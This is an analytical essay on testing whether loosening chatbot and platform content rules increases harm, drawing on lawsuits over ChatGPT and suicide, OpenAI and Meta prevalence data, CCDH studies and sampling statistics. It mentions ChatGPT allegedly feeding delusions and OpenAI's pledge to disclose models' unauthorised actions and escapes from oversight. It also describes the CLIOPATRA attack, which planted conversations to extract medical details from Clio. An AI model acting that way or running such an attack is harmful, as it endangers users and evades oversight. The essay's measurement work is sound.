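Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate makes the broader comparison in a related suit. Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The estate claims that this would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed alongside a separate one over his mother's death, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused her death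 is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. If that question must be answered separately for two deaths involving the same man and the same chatbot, we can't learn much about ChatGPT's other users from a verdict about Adam.

The number of lawsuits doesn't measure the rate either. Seven more families sued in November 2025, after heavy coverage of the Raine case, and publicity can prompt lawsuits over old cases as well as new ones. Sources also disagree about what the seven cases involved. Orlins counts four suicides and three cases of delusions, while Ferra.ru counts three suicides and four psychotic episodes.

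### OpenAI's figures for October 2025

Five days after the amended complaint, OpenAI published its own estimates of how many users were in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares for a typical week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
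| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so one person may appear in all three. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The Decoder calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for matches. It warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, so these figures need the same correction as the counts of Grok's images. OpenAI didn't publish its error rates, so the rates in these two examples are invented. If its system caught half of all real cases and never raised a false alarm, the true share of users with signs of suicidal planning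 would be 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. If it caught 80% but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people.

The 0.15% is the share of users who talk about suicide, most of whom ChatGPT may never have harmed. In a September 2025 interview quoted in the complaint, Altman guessed that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have talked to it before dying even if it had answered every one of them perfectly, though *News Alert* presents Altman's guess as an admission.

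OpenAI also reported that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. The estimate compares real conversations after the update with those under the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so the fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Clinicians assessing 630 difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental-health topics they reviewed.

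CCDH's 120-prompt test had produced the opposite result, but OpenAI's clinicians judged a newer version by OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, so both results could be accurate. The update probably was an improvement, since it did better in real conversations, automated tests and clinicians' ratings. These results don't show whether the rule changes of 2024 and 2025 had made things worse, because the comparison with earlier traffic begins in August 2025, after both changes.

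The prevalence figures have the same limitation. One week's share can't show a trend, and later measurements wouldn't provide the missing baseline from before May 2024. OpenAI could still estimate that baseline by running its current detection system on old conversations, if it has kept enough of them.

### The relaxation Altman announced

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published those figures, Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a version that could behave more like GPT-4o and act like a friend if the user wanted, and said that erotica for verified adults would follow. The Raines'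 lawyers replied in the complaint that OpenAI had never made ChatGPT restrictive.

Unusually, this announced loosening came with a rough baseline. If OpenAI measured the same shares in the same way six months later, readers could see whether signs of suicidal planning had become more common. They would also need the share of unsatisfactory replies, because a friendlier ChatGPT might attract more people who are already suicidal, which would raise the 0.15% figure even if the chatbot helped most of them. However, OpenAI has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these.

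OpenAI was also tightening other rules at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that ChatGPT was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, which OpenAI says apply its safety rules more consistently. In December, OpenAI added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec, in line with existing safeguards that tell the model to take extra care over self-harm and suicide. If bad replies became rarer for teenagers but more common for adults, a single figure for all users might not change. Separate figures for each age group would show the difference, to the extent that OpenAI can tell users' ages.

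### Eight states sue

On 14 October 2026, a year to the day after Altman's post, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice.

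The states share the same outside lawyers, and large passages of their eight complaints are identical, so the complaints can't be counted as eight independent findings. They also refer to the wrongful-death cases that families have brought, so adding the state and private suits together would count some deaths more than once.

The states may not need to prove that a looser rule caused any death. A deception claim depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. A state could win by showing that OpenAI knew its safeguards failed in long conversations while advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, even if the rules had never changed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a further claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by exposing residents to health and safety risks. That claim is closer to the question of whether harm increased across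 a population. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. According to Mint, OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections, which include parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

### What the courts could bring out

Before a trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. In the Raine case, this matters most for the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's internal reports and test data showed a sharp rise in conversations about self-harm and other crises after May 2024. The lawyers allege this "on information and belief", meaning they think it's true but don't yet have proof. If the reports exist, they would be the first evidence in the case about users in general.

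Such a rise could still have other causes, since ChatGPT was gaining users and GPT-4o arrived in the same week as the May 2024 draft. The most useful documents would therefore show when OpenAI began training on each rule, how many conversations per user were flagged each week, and the results of any trial in which only some users got the new behaviour. Internal messages could show why OpenAI made the changes. The family says the company wanted to keep people talking, and proof of that motive could matter a great deal to a jury, but it wouldn't show whether the changes had any effect.

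OpenAI may also have kept the older versions of its models. If so, experts could run a matched-prompt test using Adam's own messages. They would feed his messages up to a given day into the versions from before and after February 2025, a hundred times each, and compare the next replies. If the older version refused 95 times and the newer one 40 times, the family would have strong evidence that OpenAI's changes had made ChatGPT less safe for someone in Adam's position. The experts would still have to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between the versions. They also couldn't know whether Adam would have stopped after a refusal, rephrased the question or gone to another chatbot.

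Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins shows how much a trial can reveal. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes three weeks of hearings with hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and private texts. The jury then took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so the public saw the evidence but got no verdict on his main accusations. If OpenAI settles with the Raines before trial, the public could get neither evidence of this kind nor a verdict.

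## The monitoring data that would test a slope claim

A court can only examine records that a company kept. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept some unusually useful ones. After it loosened its moderation of users' posts in January 2025, it continued to publish estimates of how much rule-breaking content users saw. Although Meta's change applied to people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers, an AI developer could use the same method to test the slope claim. Meta's figures also show what else the developer would need to record.

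### Meta before and after January 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been censoring too much trivial content. Meta then changed its rules and its filters at the same time. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), it eased restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company kept searching for illegal and severe violations but relied more on users to report milder ones. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before removing a post.

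Meta's main measure is prevalence, the share of all content views that showed violating content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a random sample of views. It counts views instead of posts because some posts reach far more people than others. A published range such as 0.06–0.07% is a 95% confidence interval. The measure leaves out private messages, and Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* notes that it covers only harassment that reviewers can recognise without further context.

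The prevalence of harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. The increase was about one view in 10,000, but prevalence had been falling for years. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) put it at 0.14–0.15%, and the *Q3 One Pager* (2022) put it at 0.08% a year later. Most of the decline came long before Meta loosened its policy, so extending the old trend would add little to the estimated increase.

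Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
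| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

At the late 2024 rate, someone who viewed 200 posts a day would have seen a violating post of this kind about once every eight days. By the third quarter of 2025, they would have seen one every two and a half days.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further increase that spring to "changes we made to reduce mistakes" and adds that the company had taken steps to limit it. This is the clearest admission by any company so far that loosening a policy increased the content its rules forbid. The increase was in what users saw, and Meta did not measure whether seeing it hurt them.

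### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals?

Meta also measured the benefit it was after. In December 2024 it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It then reported cutting mistakes in the United States by half by the end of March 2025, and by more than 75% by the summer. But the number of mistakes also falls if a company simply removes less:

mistaken removals = removals × share of removals that were mistakes

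Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. That drop alone would have halved the number of mistaken removals, even if Meta's software had become no better at recognising violations.

The share of removals that were correct, which Meta calls precision, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) first reported it, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. If the mistaken share fell from 15% to 9% while removals halved, mistakes would fall by about 70%, close to what Meta reported for the United States. This check is rough because the figures cover different countries and kinds of content. It suggests that Meta became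 somewhat more accurate but achieved much of the reduction in mistakes by removing less, which in signal detection theory is mainly a change in threshold.

### When the definition moves

Meta's reviewers label each view according to the company's current policies, so a looser rule can lower prevalence even if users see more of the content that the old rule banned. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views show content banned under the old rule, and the new rule permits the content in four of those 10. If views of both the permitted and the still-banned content then grow by half, users see 15 of these items per 10,000 views, but only nine break the new rule, so the published prevalence falls from 10 to nine per 10,000.

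This affects Meta's strongest reply to its critics. In June 2026 a spokesman said that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased throughout 2025. But Meta had loosened its rules on such speech in January 2025, so the published figure could have stayed flat whether or not users saw more of what the old rules banned.

Changes in labelling can also push prevalence up. Meta attributed the higher figures for violent content in the third quarter of 2025 largely to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. That may be right, but Meta did not publish how much of the rise came from the new labels. If reviewers with and without the better training had labelled the same few thousand views, readers could have separated the effect of labelling from a real increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then announced that the company was starting to use AI tools to help measure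 prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Those reports, summarised in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), contain the rise to 0.20–0.21%. Events in the world may have caused that rise, as Meta says, but the measurement method was changing at about the same time.

A dispute between Meta and the ADL shows why researchers need to label content under both the old and new rules. The ADL collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025, and blamed Meta's rollback for a spike in antisemitism. According to JNS, a Jewish news agency, Meta replied that its rules before January would also have allowed all but one of the comments the ADL quoted. If so, the looser rules can't explain why those comments stayed up. Anyone with the comments and both versions of the rules could check Meta's claim.

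### The same loosening counted from outside

A CCDH study published in June 2026 avoided the problem of changing definitions. CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the House of Representatives, from the six months before and after Meta's change. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), a WIRED article, reports that CCDH used an AI system to judge comments from both periods by Meta's current policies. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reports that the total number of abusive comments more than tripled.

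Ynetnews adds a number that changes the picture. The sample contained 2.2 million comments from before the change and 5.6 million from after it. Dividing by those totals gives the last column:

| Comments CCDH judged abusive | Before | After | Growth in number | Growth per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
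| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |

Harassment grew at the same rate as total comments. Threats and hateful comments became a larger share of all comments, but the increase was much smaller than the headlines suggested.

Growth in number is the better guide to what politicians faced, since a congresswoman who receives four times as many threats is no safer if she also gets more polite comments. Growth per comment is the better guide to the effect of the looser moderation, because Meta had also begun recommending political posts more widely, which increased the total number of comments.

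Even the per-comment figures don't isolate the effect of moderation. The months before January 2025 included an election campaign, the months after it included a new president's first half-year, and CCDH had no comparison group. Its classifier was correct about 79% of the time, and its errors would distort the growth rates if they were more common in one period. Two six-month totals, one before the change and one after, are also too few to support CCDH's claim that abuse and the fall in enforcement "track one another almost exactly", because any two things that moved in January would appear to track each other.

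Meta's flat prevalence and CCDH's rising count could both be accurate. Meta's figure covers everything users view on Facebook, and comments under politicians' posts are a tiny part of that. A developer that published only a total for all users could miss a similar concentration of harm in one group.

### What an AI developer would have to record

The invented company lets its chatbot write graphic violence for novelists but still forbids threats against real people. To learn whether allowing the graphic violence led to more threats, it would need more data than Meta published.

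The monitoring data would begin with a dated log of every change a company made to its written rules, models, system prompts and filters, showing when each change reached users and how many users it reached. The log should also list new features, abuse-reporting buttons and instructions for reviewers. Meta has given at least four kinds of cause for its violent-content figures in six quarters, and outsiders could use a log to check those explanations against the dates.

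Before each release, the company would send matched prompts to the old and new versions. The prompts should cover the newly permitted category, neighbouring categories that remain forbidden, and an unrelated one such as tax fraud. They should include harmless requests and long conversations as well as single harmful messages.

After the release, the company would estimate prevalence from random samples of real conversations, judged under one fixed definition. To do this, it would label each sampled answer twice, once by the old rule and once by the new one. It could then publish both series.

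It would also count attempts separately from successes, because a rise in forbidden answers can come from either side of a simple product:

forbidden answers per conversation = forbidden requests per conversation × share of those requests answered

Here the same doubling arises in two ways:

| In a million conversations | Old rule | New rule, if spillover | New rule, if attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
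| Forbidden requests | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Forbidden requests answered | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share answered | 2% | 4% | 2% |

A company that counted only the answers would see 100 become 200 and wouldn't know whether to retrain the model or discourage the requests.

The company would need to report forbidden answers both per user and per conversation. If the looser rule makes people talk to the chatbot twice as often, forbidden answers per conversation may stay constant while forbidden answers per user double. A person's risk follows the per-user rate. The company should also publish separate figures for minors and for people who show signs of a crisis.

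Complaints, police requests and press reports should be linked to the conversation that produced the output and to the version of the rules that applied. Investigators could then check whether the looser release produced the schoolboy's threatening story. These records can't replace random samples, though. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a system for estimating prevalence daily, found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports.

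Finally, the company would release the looser version to some randomly chosen users before the others. Both groups would then experience the same news, school holidays and product updates, so the rule would be the only difference between them apart from chance.

### Results for and against each slope claim

The slope claim combines spillover, attraction and the ratchet, and each needs its own test:

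| Prediction | Supporting result | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover: the model complies more often in categories still forbidden | The looser version answers a larger share of identical forbidden requests | The share stays the same in a test large enough to detect a serious rise |
| Attraction: permitted uses lead people to try forbidden ones | Users who randomly get the looser rule make more forbidden requests than the others | Both groups make about as many, and requests from new accounts don't rise after the announcement |
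| Ratchet: one loosening makes the next more likely | Companies that loosen a rule go on to loosen more than similar companies that don't, and their records give the earlier step as a reason | Later steps were planned before the earlier one, or similar companies take them just as often without it |

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't by itself count against any of these predictions, because a small test would usually produce that result even if they were true. The company should state in advance how large an increase it would consider serious, then show that its confidence interval excludes an increase of that size.

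To test for spillover, the company should also compare versions that differ only in policy. If it releases a more capable model on the same day as the new policy, it should train a version of that model under the old rules, as OpenAI did with its experimental pair for safe completions. Otherwise the new model may answer more forbidden requests because it is better at following instructions.

The random comparison would miss any rise in forbidden requests from people who come to misuse the chatbot after hearing that its policy is looser. The company would assign these newcomers to both groups at random, so forbidden requests would rise equally in both. Counting forbidden requests from new accounts before and after the announcement would reveal such a rise, but there would be no control group. Loosening the rule in some countries first would make a synthetic control possible.

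The company can't test the ratchet by dividing users into groups, because the ratchet concerns the company's own decisions. It makes perhaps a few such decisions a year, so researchers would have to pool the histories of many companies. Those companies influence one another, so it's hard to find any that weren't affected by a rival's loosening. Dated internal plans would help, because if they show that a company had scheduled three loosenings before making the first, the first didn't cause the others.

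Meta's record is mixed. It took steps to limit the rise in violent content in 2025, and prevalence fell later that year after it adjusted its detection software, so a loosening need not be permanent. But in March 2026 Meta announced that its policy on groups linked to violence would change to remove QAnon and Antifa content that appears with signs of a threat. This looks like a further loosening. Meta said the purpose was to streamline a definition and didn't connect the change with those of January 2025, so it is weak evidence that one loosening leads to another.

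### From four incidents to eight

Serious incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they are often too rare to compare. Suppose the company links four to its chatbot in the six months before a loosening and eight in the six months after. If use stayed constant and the rule had no effect, each of the 12 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either period, like a tossed coin. The chance that at least eight would fall in the later period is

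p = (495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.19

The denominator is 2¹², the number of ways 12 coins can land. The numerators are the numbers of ways to get eight, nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads. This is a one-sided p-value, because it counts only increases. Chance alone would produce eight or more increases about one time in five.

The observed rate of such incidents doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 9, so the looser rule might have halved them or multiplied them by nine. A critic would mislead the public by announcing that harm had doubled, and so would a company by announcing no significant change.

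The smallest exact doubling of incidents that reaches the one-sided 5% level is from 10 to 20, with a p-value of 0.049. If use also grew, the increase must be larger to be significant. For example, if the number of conversations grew by half between the two periods, we would expect 60% of the incidents in the later one even if the rate per conversation stayed the same. The p-value for a rise from four incidents to eight would then be 0.44 instead of 0.19.

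### How many answers to sample

Forbidden answers are more common than serious incidents, so a comparison of prevalence has a better chance of detecting a change. The usual formula for the number of answers to sample in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If violating answers rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000, p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.0002 and n is about 235,000.

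| Violating answers before and after | Answers to sample in each group | Violating answers expected in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 and 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 and 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million | 24 and 47 |
| 1 and 1.5 per 10,000 | 785,000 | 78 and 118 |

The first three rows have the same value in the last column because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of violations found, not the number of harmless answers. Detecting a 50% increase instead of a doubling takes more than three times as many answers.

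The formula assumes that the sampled answers are independent. Twenty answers to the same determined user are not, so the company should sample one answer per user or enlarge the sample. If it samples one per user, it would have to give frequent users more weight to estimate a rate per conversation.

Labelling errors can greatly increase the number of answers needed. If the labelling software wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, then when the true rate doubles from about 1 to 2 per 10,000, the flagged share rises only from about 11 to 12 per 10,000. Detecting that difference takes about 1.8 million answers per group. Alternatively, people could check every flagged answer, which at these rates would mean checking a few hundred in each sample of 235,000.

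The company can also sample suspicious conversations more heavily, as Meta does with the parts of its platforms where violations are more common. Suppose a filter flags 1% of answers, and those contain 80% of the violations. With an overall rate of 1 per 10,000, the estimate comes from two parts:

1% × 0.8% + 99% × 0.002% ≈ 0.01%

If about a sixth of the sample came from the flagged answers, detecting a doubling would take 67,000 answers per group instead of 235,000. The estimate stays correct even if the filter misses many violations, because the sample still includes answers it didn't flag. A company that examined only the flagged answers would never find the violations the filter missed.

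These samples would take people a long time to read, though they are small compared with a popular chatbot's traffic. Software can do most of the labelling, but the conversations are private, which is a harder problem.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain.

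Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. Clio categorised them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used Clio to watch for unexpected behaviour after launching new capabilities and to find filters that flag too much or too little.

This would suit the search for attraction, because an analyst could see whether requests about violence against real people grew after the loosening, or whether users had found a misuse that nobody had written a test for. Clio can also show which groups of conversations contain the most refusals, which would help the company find harmless requests that it still refuses.

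Clio is less suitable for counting rare forbidden answers. In a sample of 235,000 conversations with one violation per 10,000, about 24 would contain one. Clio discards groups below a minimum size to protect individuals. If that minimum were 50, it would discard a group made up of only these 24 conversations, and it would still discard the group if the rate doubled and there were 47. Its 94% accuracy on broad topics is also far too low to measure something that happens once in 10,000 answers. The company would need a separate classifier, with people checking what it flags.

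Clio's protections may also be weaker than they looked. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in their own copy of the system and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. This matters more as access widens, and in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers could study Claude's use through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. An outside audit had failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that it didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations knowing that the summaries will be published.

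A test of the slope claim needs only counts of users, requests, refusals and violations in fixed categories, so the company can avoid much of the privacy risk by not publishing written descriptions. It can protect the counts by adding a small random number to each one before publishing it, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. If each user contributes at most one conversation, a common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is small compared with the chance variation of about 5 in a count of 24. Somebody at the company would still have to look at the flagged conversations, so users should know that this can happen.

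### Is it right to randomise a suspected danger?

A random trial of a looser rule exposes people to something critics believe is dangerous. The best argument for such a trial is that companies already release looser rules to everyone at once. Giving the rule to a random tenth of users instead exposes fewer people and produces better evidence. This argument fails if the company would otherwise have kept the old rule, because then the trial causes the exposure.

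Consent is harder to obtain than in a medical trial. An adult user could agree to try a looser chatbot, but the company can't ask in advance for the consent of other people who might be harmed, such as the classmate in the schoolboy's story or a woman whose photo someone edits. Random release is therefore easier to defend for rules whose main risk falls on the user, such as those on explicit fiction for adults, than for rules on pictures of real people.

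Leaving out minors and people with signs of a crisis would protect some of those most at risk, but the results wouldn't apply to them. A favourable trial among healthy adults would therefore be no reason to extend the rule to teenagers. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so the results may not apply to those users either, but the comparison stays fair if the company assigns the rule at random after people have volunteered.

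The company should decide beforehand which results would make it stop the release, and let someone outside the product team check them. Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely, since each one is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the stopping threshold. The company should accept some false alarms, because stopping a safe release by mistake deprives some users of a feature for a few weeks, while continuing a dangerous one could do much more harm. It also has to monitor the group that keeps the old rule, because a long trial harms those users too if they are refused legitimate help more often.

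Some harms are too severe to study with a trial of this kind. Nobody should give randomly chosen users a better chance of getting working instructions for a biological weapon to see what they do with them. For such requests, evaluators have to rely on matched prompts, and a single dangerous answer is reason enough to act without waiting for a statistically significant result.

The company can often measure spillover without showing users any answers from the looser version. It can take a random sample of real requests, have both versions of the model answer them, and show users only the old version's answers. Because both versions answer the same requests, this also takes a smaller sample. If the looser version gives every forbidden answer that the old one gives, plus one more per 10,000 requests, about 79,000 requests would be enough for an 80% chance of a significant result in McNemar's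 test. That is the best case, and the sample would have to be larger if the old version sometimes gave a forbidden answer where the looser one didn't. The method can't measure attraction, because users who never see the looser answers have no reason to ask for anything different.

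## What developers publish and what the law requires

A developer could collect all of this data without publishing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each publish some of what outsiders would need to test whether loosening a policy caused harm, but they publish different parts, so nobody can combine the figures to test one company's change.

| Company | Most useful disclosure | Main gap |
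|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated versions of the Model Spec, and system cards with updates | No regular estimate of how often real answers break the rules |
| Anthropic | System cards with rates for both harmful answers and wrongful refusals | The test prompts have changed between releases |
| Google | Changes in violations and unjustified refusals from one Gemini model to the next | Changes only, without the underlying rates |
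| Meta | Repeated estimates of prevalence | They cover people's posts, not a chatbot's answers |
| xAI | Grok's system prompts, with dated edits | Nothing about training or filters |

Google and xAI may publish more than these entries suggest.

### From policy dates to bans

OpenAI keeps a good record of its policy changes, but the entries are close together. *Safety*, its running list of announcements, has four relevant entries for October 2026. OpenAI published safety documents for an update to two existing models on the 7th and for a new model on the 26th. It revised the Model Spec on the 29th and announced new limits on violent content on the 30th. If violations had doubled between September and November, any of the four could have been the cause. The list also gives the dates of announcements, which can be earlier than the dates changes take effect. The limits on violent content were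 due to reach users some weeks after they were announced.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025 on GitHub, a site that records the date of every edit. That is a better record of one layer than most companies provide. It wouldn't have helped much with the undressing of people in photos, though, because the main question there was when the filters changed.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares it directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro on both violations and unjustified refusals. This is closer to a matched-prompt test than comparing scores from separate documents would be. But the card doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't calculate d′ or tell whether the newer model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or has just shifted its threshold for refusing.

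Ban data is the weakest of the data developers publish. OpenAI's transparency page gives no total for banned accounts. Anthropic has published half-yearly totals, but not the number of active accounts, so readers can't calculate a ban rate. Ban totals also measure accounts rather than people, and a banned user may open a second account and continue as before.

OpenAI has started to publish some figures on how much people use its products. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions the company's first report on teenagers' use, from October 2026, which put the average at under 15 minutes a day. That average would help as a denominator, but it gives little information about the heaviest users, such as Adam Raine, who allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

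Giving outside researchers access could fill some of these gaps, and Anthropic's pilot with Clio is a start. Without access, researchers depend on outputs that happen to be public, such as Grok's pictures on X.

### Misuse reports

OpenAI also publishes case studies of people misusing its models. HotNews.ro's *Raport OpenAI* describes the February 2026 report. OpenAI had banned accounts connected with Chinese law enforcement, one of which had tried to use ChatGPT in a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Another group of accounts ran a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia, which OpenAI thought was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

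Case studies like these can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had written a test for, but they can't show whether misuse is rising, because OpenAI chooses which cases to describe and doesn't say how many it left out. A tally of the cases, like a tally of entries in an incident database, would also count the dating scheme the same as an account that harmed nobody.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to report its models' own misbehaviour. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it will disclose unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, even if nobody was harmed. OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine. The same argument applies to decisions about content policy, but the kinds of incident OpenAI named don't include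 a user getting dangerous help they asked for.

The public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, England, examined a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had used AI. *Southport Inquiry*, a news summary from Head Topics, reports that the attacks killed more than 70 people and involved eleven AI models, though it gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, said it wasn't surprising that ChatGPT appeared so often, since it is by far the most widely used chatbot.

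Fishman's explanation is plausible, and it could be tested by comparing ChatGPT's share of chatbot use with its share of the cases. If both were 70%, ChatGPT would be no more dangerous per conversation than its rivals, but if it had 70% of use and 95% of the cases, his explanation would fail. The companies hold the usage figures needed for this comparison. Even then, the list would not show whether AI made a difference, because it records only that attackers used AI, and some of them would have found the same information elsewhere.

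The inquiry also heard that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. Safe completions may explain part of this gap, because they replace some refusals with partial answers. It would be more useful to compare how much operational detail each model gave.

### Police referrals before and after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, and its staff had considered telling the police but decided against it. Since the killings, the number of users OpenAI reports to the police has become a public measure of how dangerous ChatGPT's users are and how well OpenAI handles them.

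Two figures are available. Mint, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year at the time of an internal meeting in summer 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, quotes OpenAI's own figure for July to September 2026. To compare them, the quarterly figure has to be multiplied by four:

4 × 200 = 800 referrals a year

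800 / 30 ≈ 27 times as many

800 / 15 ≈ 53 times as many

Growth in users can explain only part of the rise in referrals. ChatGPT's weekly users had already grown fourfold in the year to August 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put them at more than 900 million in February. Even if users had grown fivefold between the two figures, referrals per user would have risen by a factor of five to eleven.

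OpenAI had also changed its criteria for referring users to police. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and found no credible or imminent planning in Van Rootselaar's account. After the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that it had made the threshold "more flexible". Staff could now refer a user who hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time, if there might still be a risk of imminent violence, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

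OpenAI told the ministers that it had made this change "several months ago", so the change apparently came before the shooting, though OpenAI didn't tell Global News the exact date. The shooting probably raised the number of referrals further, because OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its criteria and any reviewer who remembered Tumbler Ridge would have had a strong reason to report a doubtful case. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* quotes the office of Canada's AI minister as saying that OpenAI had also reviewed past cases and was now in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the RCMP, Canada's national police. Such a review could lead to referrals in 2026 over conversations from 2025.

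Suppose OpenAI investigated 1,000 accounts each quarter, three of which belonged to people who would go on to attack someone. It might refer five accounts to police under the old criteria and 200 under the new ones, a 40-fold rise with no change in violence. The rise might still be an improvement if the five included one future attacker and the 200 included all three, but police would then have visited 197 people who weren't going to attack anyone.

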